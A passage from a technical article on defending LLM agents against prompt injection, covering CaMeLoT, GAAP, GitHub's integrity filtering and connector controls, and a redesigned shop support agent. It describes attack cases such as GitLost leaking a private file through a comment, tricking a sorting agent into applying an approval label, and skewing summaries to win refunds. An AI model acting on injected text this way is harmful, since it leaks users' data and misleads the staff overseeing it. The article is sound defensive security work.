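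Nikolaou and colleagues' *CaMeLoT* adds a check on the order of steps in a CaMeL plan. For example, a company could require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. The system would reject any plan that lacked the approval step before it ran any tools, then report the fault to the planner, which could try again. SPA forbids such retries because a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. The danger seems smaller in CaMeLoT because the planner hasn't read any outside text at that stage, but the approach works only if the policies are complete.

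A system called GAAP gives up some protection to complete more tasks. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, designed it to stop private data from reaching anyone the user hasn't approved. It lets the agent revise its plan after seeing results, and it asks the user before sending an item to a new recipient. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it blocked all seven kinds of data-theft attack across 20 tasks. It completed at most 10 percent fewer tasks than an unprotected agent on the benchmarks, but it cost 2.9 times as much to run and averaged 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

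GAAP controls who receives data, so it wouldn't stop a false refund that discloses nothing private. Its flexibility matters on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks take unexpected turns. Stanley and colleagues cite the benchmark's own result that CaMeL completed none of those tasks, and suspect it failed because it can't change its plan.

### When the job needs all three properties

The main objection to these designs is that useful agents often need untrusted text, private data and the power to act. Meta concedes that some uses people want don't fit its rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive. Girrens and Wang likewise find that many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data. A support agent, for example, has to use a customer's message to decide what to do.

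A designer who can't remove a property can limit it. If the agent can read only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, a malicious ticket can expose little private data. The agent still has access to private data, but it has only roughly the customer's privileges, in line with the rule of thumb that David C cites.

Another way to limit the damage is to pass on only a small, fixed set of values from the outsider's text. "Refund", "exchange" and "delivery question" are enough to choose the next step in many tickets. This is more practical for a support queue than for the general assistants in AgentDojo, because a company sees the same few requests every day and can write a rule for each. The benchmark has no help desk, so its figures may overstate how much usefulness a support queue would lose.

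Human approval can cover what remains, but only if requests are infrequent. GAAP's users faced an average of 1.5 questions per task, but one early task needed seven, and would have needed 57 if the system had not remembered earlier answers. Staff who faced seven questions per ticket would soon approve them without reading, which Meta also warns about.

The objection is strongest for coding agents that fix bugs strangers report. No one can list every acceptable program in advance, and the stranger's description is supposed to shape the code. The best available limit is to treat the agent's work as a proposal, test it on a machine without secrets, and have a person review it before anyone puts it to real use. Trail of Bits' demonstration with a tampered lock file showed that this review can also fail.

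### Controls that products now include

GitHub has built several of these limits into Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine, and separate containers hold the login tokens for GitHub and the AI model. The agent can read GitHub but can't change it directly. It submits proposed changes to a component called safe outputs, and ordinary code checks them after the agent has finished.

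The workflow's author lists which kinds of change to allow and limits how many, for example to three pull requests per run. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, the system blocks any kind of change not on the list. The checks can also remove secrets and web addresses from the text.

A workflow restricted to certain types of change can still write unsafe content. In Levi's *GitLost* attack, the workflow was allowed to post a comment, and the comment contained a private file. A scan for secrets would be unlikely to stop an ordinary document.

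GitHub also filters what the agent reads. GitHub assigns each item a level of trust, based mainly on the author association, and removes anything below the workflow's minimum:

| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Merged | Only changes that the project has accepted |
| Approved | Also text from owners, members and collaborators, and from accounts a maintainer has listed |
| Unapproved | Also text from earlier contributors and first-time contributors |
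| None | Everything except text from blocked accounts |

Public repositories use "approved" by default, which excludes most outsiders. That default should have hidden the issue in Levi's attack, but the workflow may have used a lower level, or the attack may predate the default. The workflow may also have put the issue's text straight into the agent's instructions, as some do, which would bypass the filter because it checks what GitHub's tools return.

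The filter is off by default in private repositories, and turning it on may not help much, because GitHub treats everything in a private repository as approved. If an integration copies customers' tickets into private issues, the customers' text will pass through the filter.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests the "unapproved" level for sorting agents. By GitHub's definitions, that level hides reports from people with no association with the project, including most strangers who report bugs. Yet the maintenance guide describes its sorting agent, which uses this level, as seeing all incoming content. A project that wants every stranger's report sorted would need the "none" level, and GitHub advises reviewing the output of such workflows before applying it.

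Maintainers can also approve an outsider's issue for agents by adding a designated label. This is convenient, but it is risky if the agent that sorts issues can add the same label. An attacker could then write an issue that tricks the sorting agent into approving it for another agent that writes code. Only people should be able to apply the approval label.

GitHub's MCP connector, which people use with other agents, has separate controls:

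| Control in GitHub's connector | Default |
|---|---|
| Remove unsafe HTML and some hidden text | On |
| Block secrets in what the agent posts to public repositories | On |
| Show only text from people who can change the code (lockdown mode) | Off |
| Let the agent read but not write (read-only mode) | Off |

GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode for public repositories. It would have hidden the outsider's issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but it also hides genuine reports, so it suits a developer's assistant better than an agent that sorts incoming reports. GitHub notes that a user with write access can override the block on secrets.

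People without write access can start Anthropic's Claude Code Action only if a maintainer's settings allow it. Blocking them doesn't remove their text from an issue that a maintainer asks the agent to handle.

The controls in help-desk and chat products mostly govern access. Zendesk's email check, which is on by default, and Slack's search rules don't remove an outsider's instructions from what an agent reads. Slackbot requires confirmation before making changes in connected products, which restricts Meta's property [C], an agent's ability to change state or communicate externally.

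### The furniture shop's agent, redesigned

In a safer version of the invented support agent, a model with no tools reads each ticket and enters the category, order number, requested action and a short summary in a form, which ordinary code then processes.

| Task | Original agent | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Every customer's | Code fetches one order, if it belongs to the ticket's confirmed sender |
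| Refund money | The agent issues it | Code applies a fixed rule, and an employee decides everything else |
| Send email | To anyone | Code replies only to the address on the order |
| Change account details | Not included | An employee makes the change |

The code takes the refund amount from the order record, never from the ticket. It checks that the warehouse has received the item and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, then returns the money to the card used for the purchase. If the shop caps automatic refunds at $30 each and 20 a day, it can lose at most $600 a day through them, however persuasive the tickets are.

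A second model, also without tools, drafts replies from the ticket and that one order. Before sending a draft, the code checks whether anyone else is copied into the ticket, since they would also see the order details. The code also removes links and uses fixed wording for anything about money, so a customer can't get the model to promise a discount in the shop's name.

The redesigned system is less capable. It can't search other orders for a pattern of faults, help someone who has lost access to their email, or make an exception for a sympathetic case. Employees have to do that work, so the shop saves less than it hoped.

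A malicious ticket can still get a false label, such as "urgent", and move ahead of other customers' tickets. It can also distort the summary. Costa and colleagues note that text in an email could make a quarantined model return an empty summary. A misleading summary would be more useful to a dishonest customer. If the summary says that a sofa arrived damaged and that the photographs confirm it, an employee may approve a refund without opening the photographs.

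*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "judgment manipulation". The text skews a decision that depends on reading it, even though the model doesn't mistake the text for a command. Taking away the model's tools doesn't prevent this. The shop can make the deception harder by showing the employee the original ticket and the order record beside the summary, and by checking a sample of labels each week.

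A thief with access to a customer's mailbox would also pass the sender check. The system would show the thief that customer's order and might refund it to the customer's own card, but it wouldn't show them anyone else's orders.
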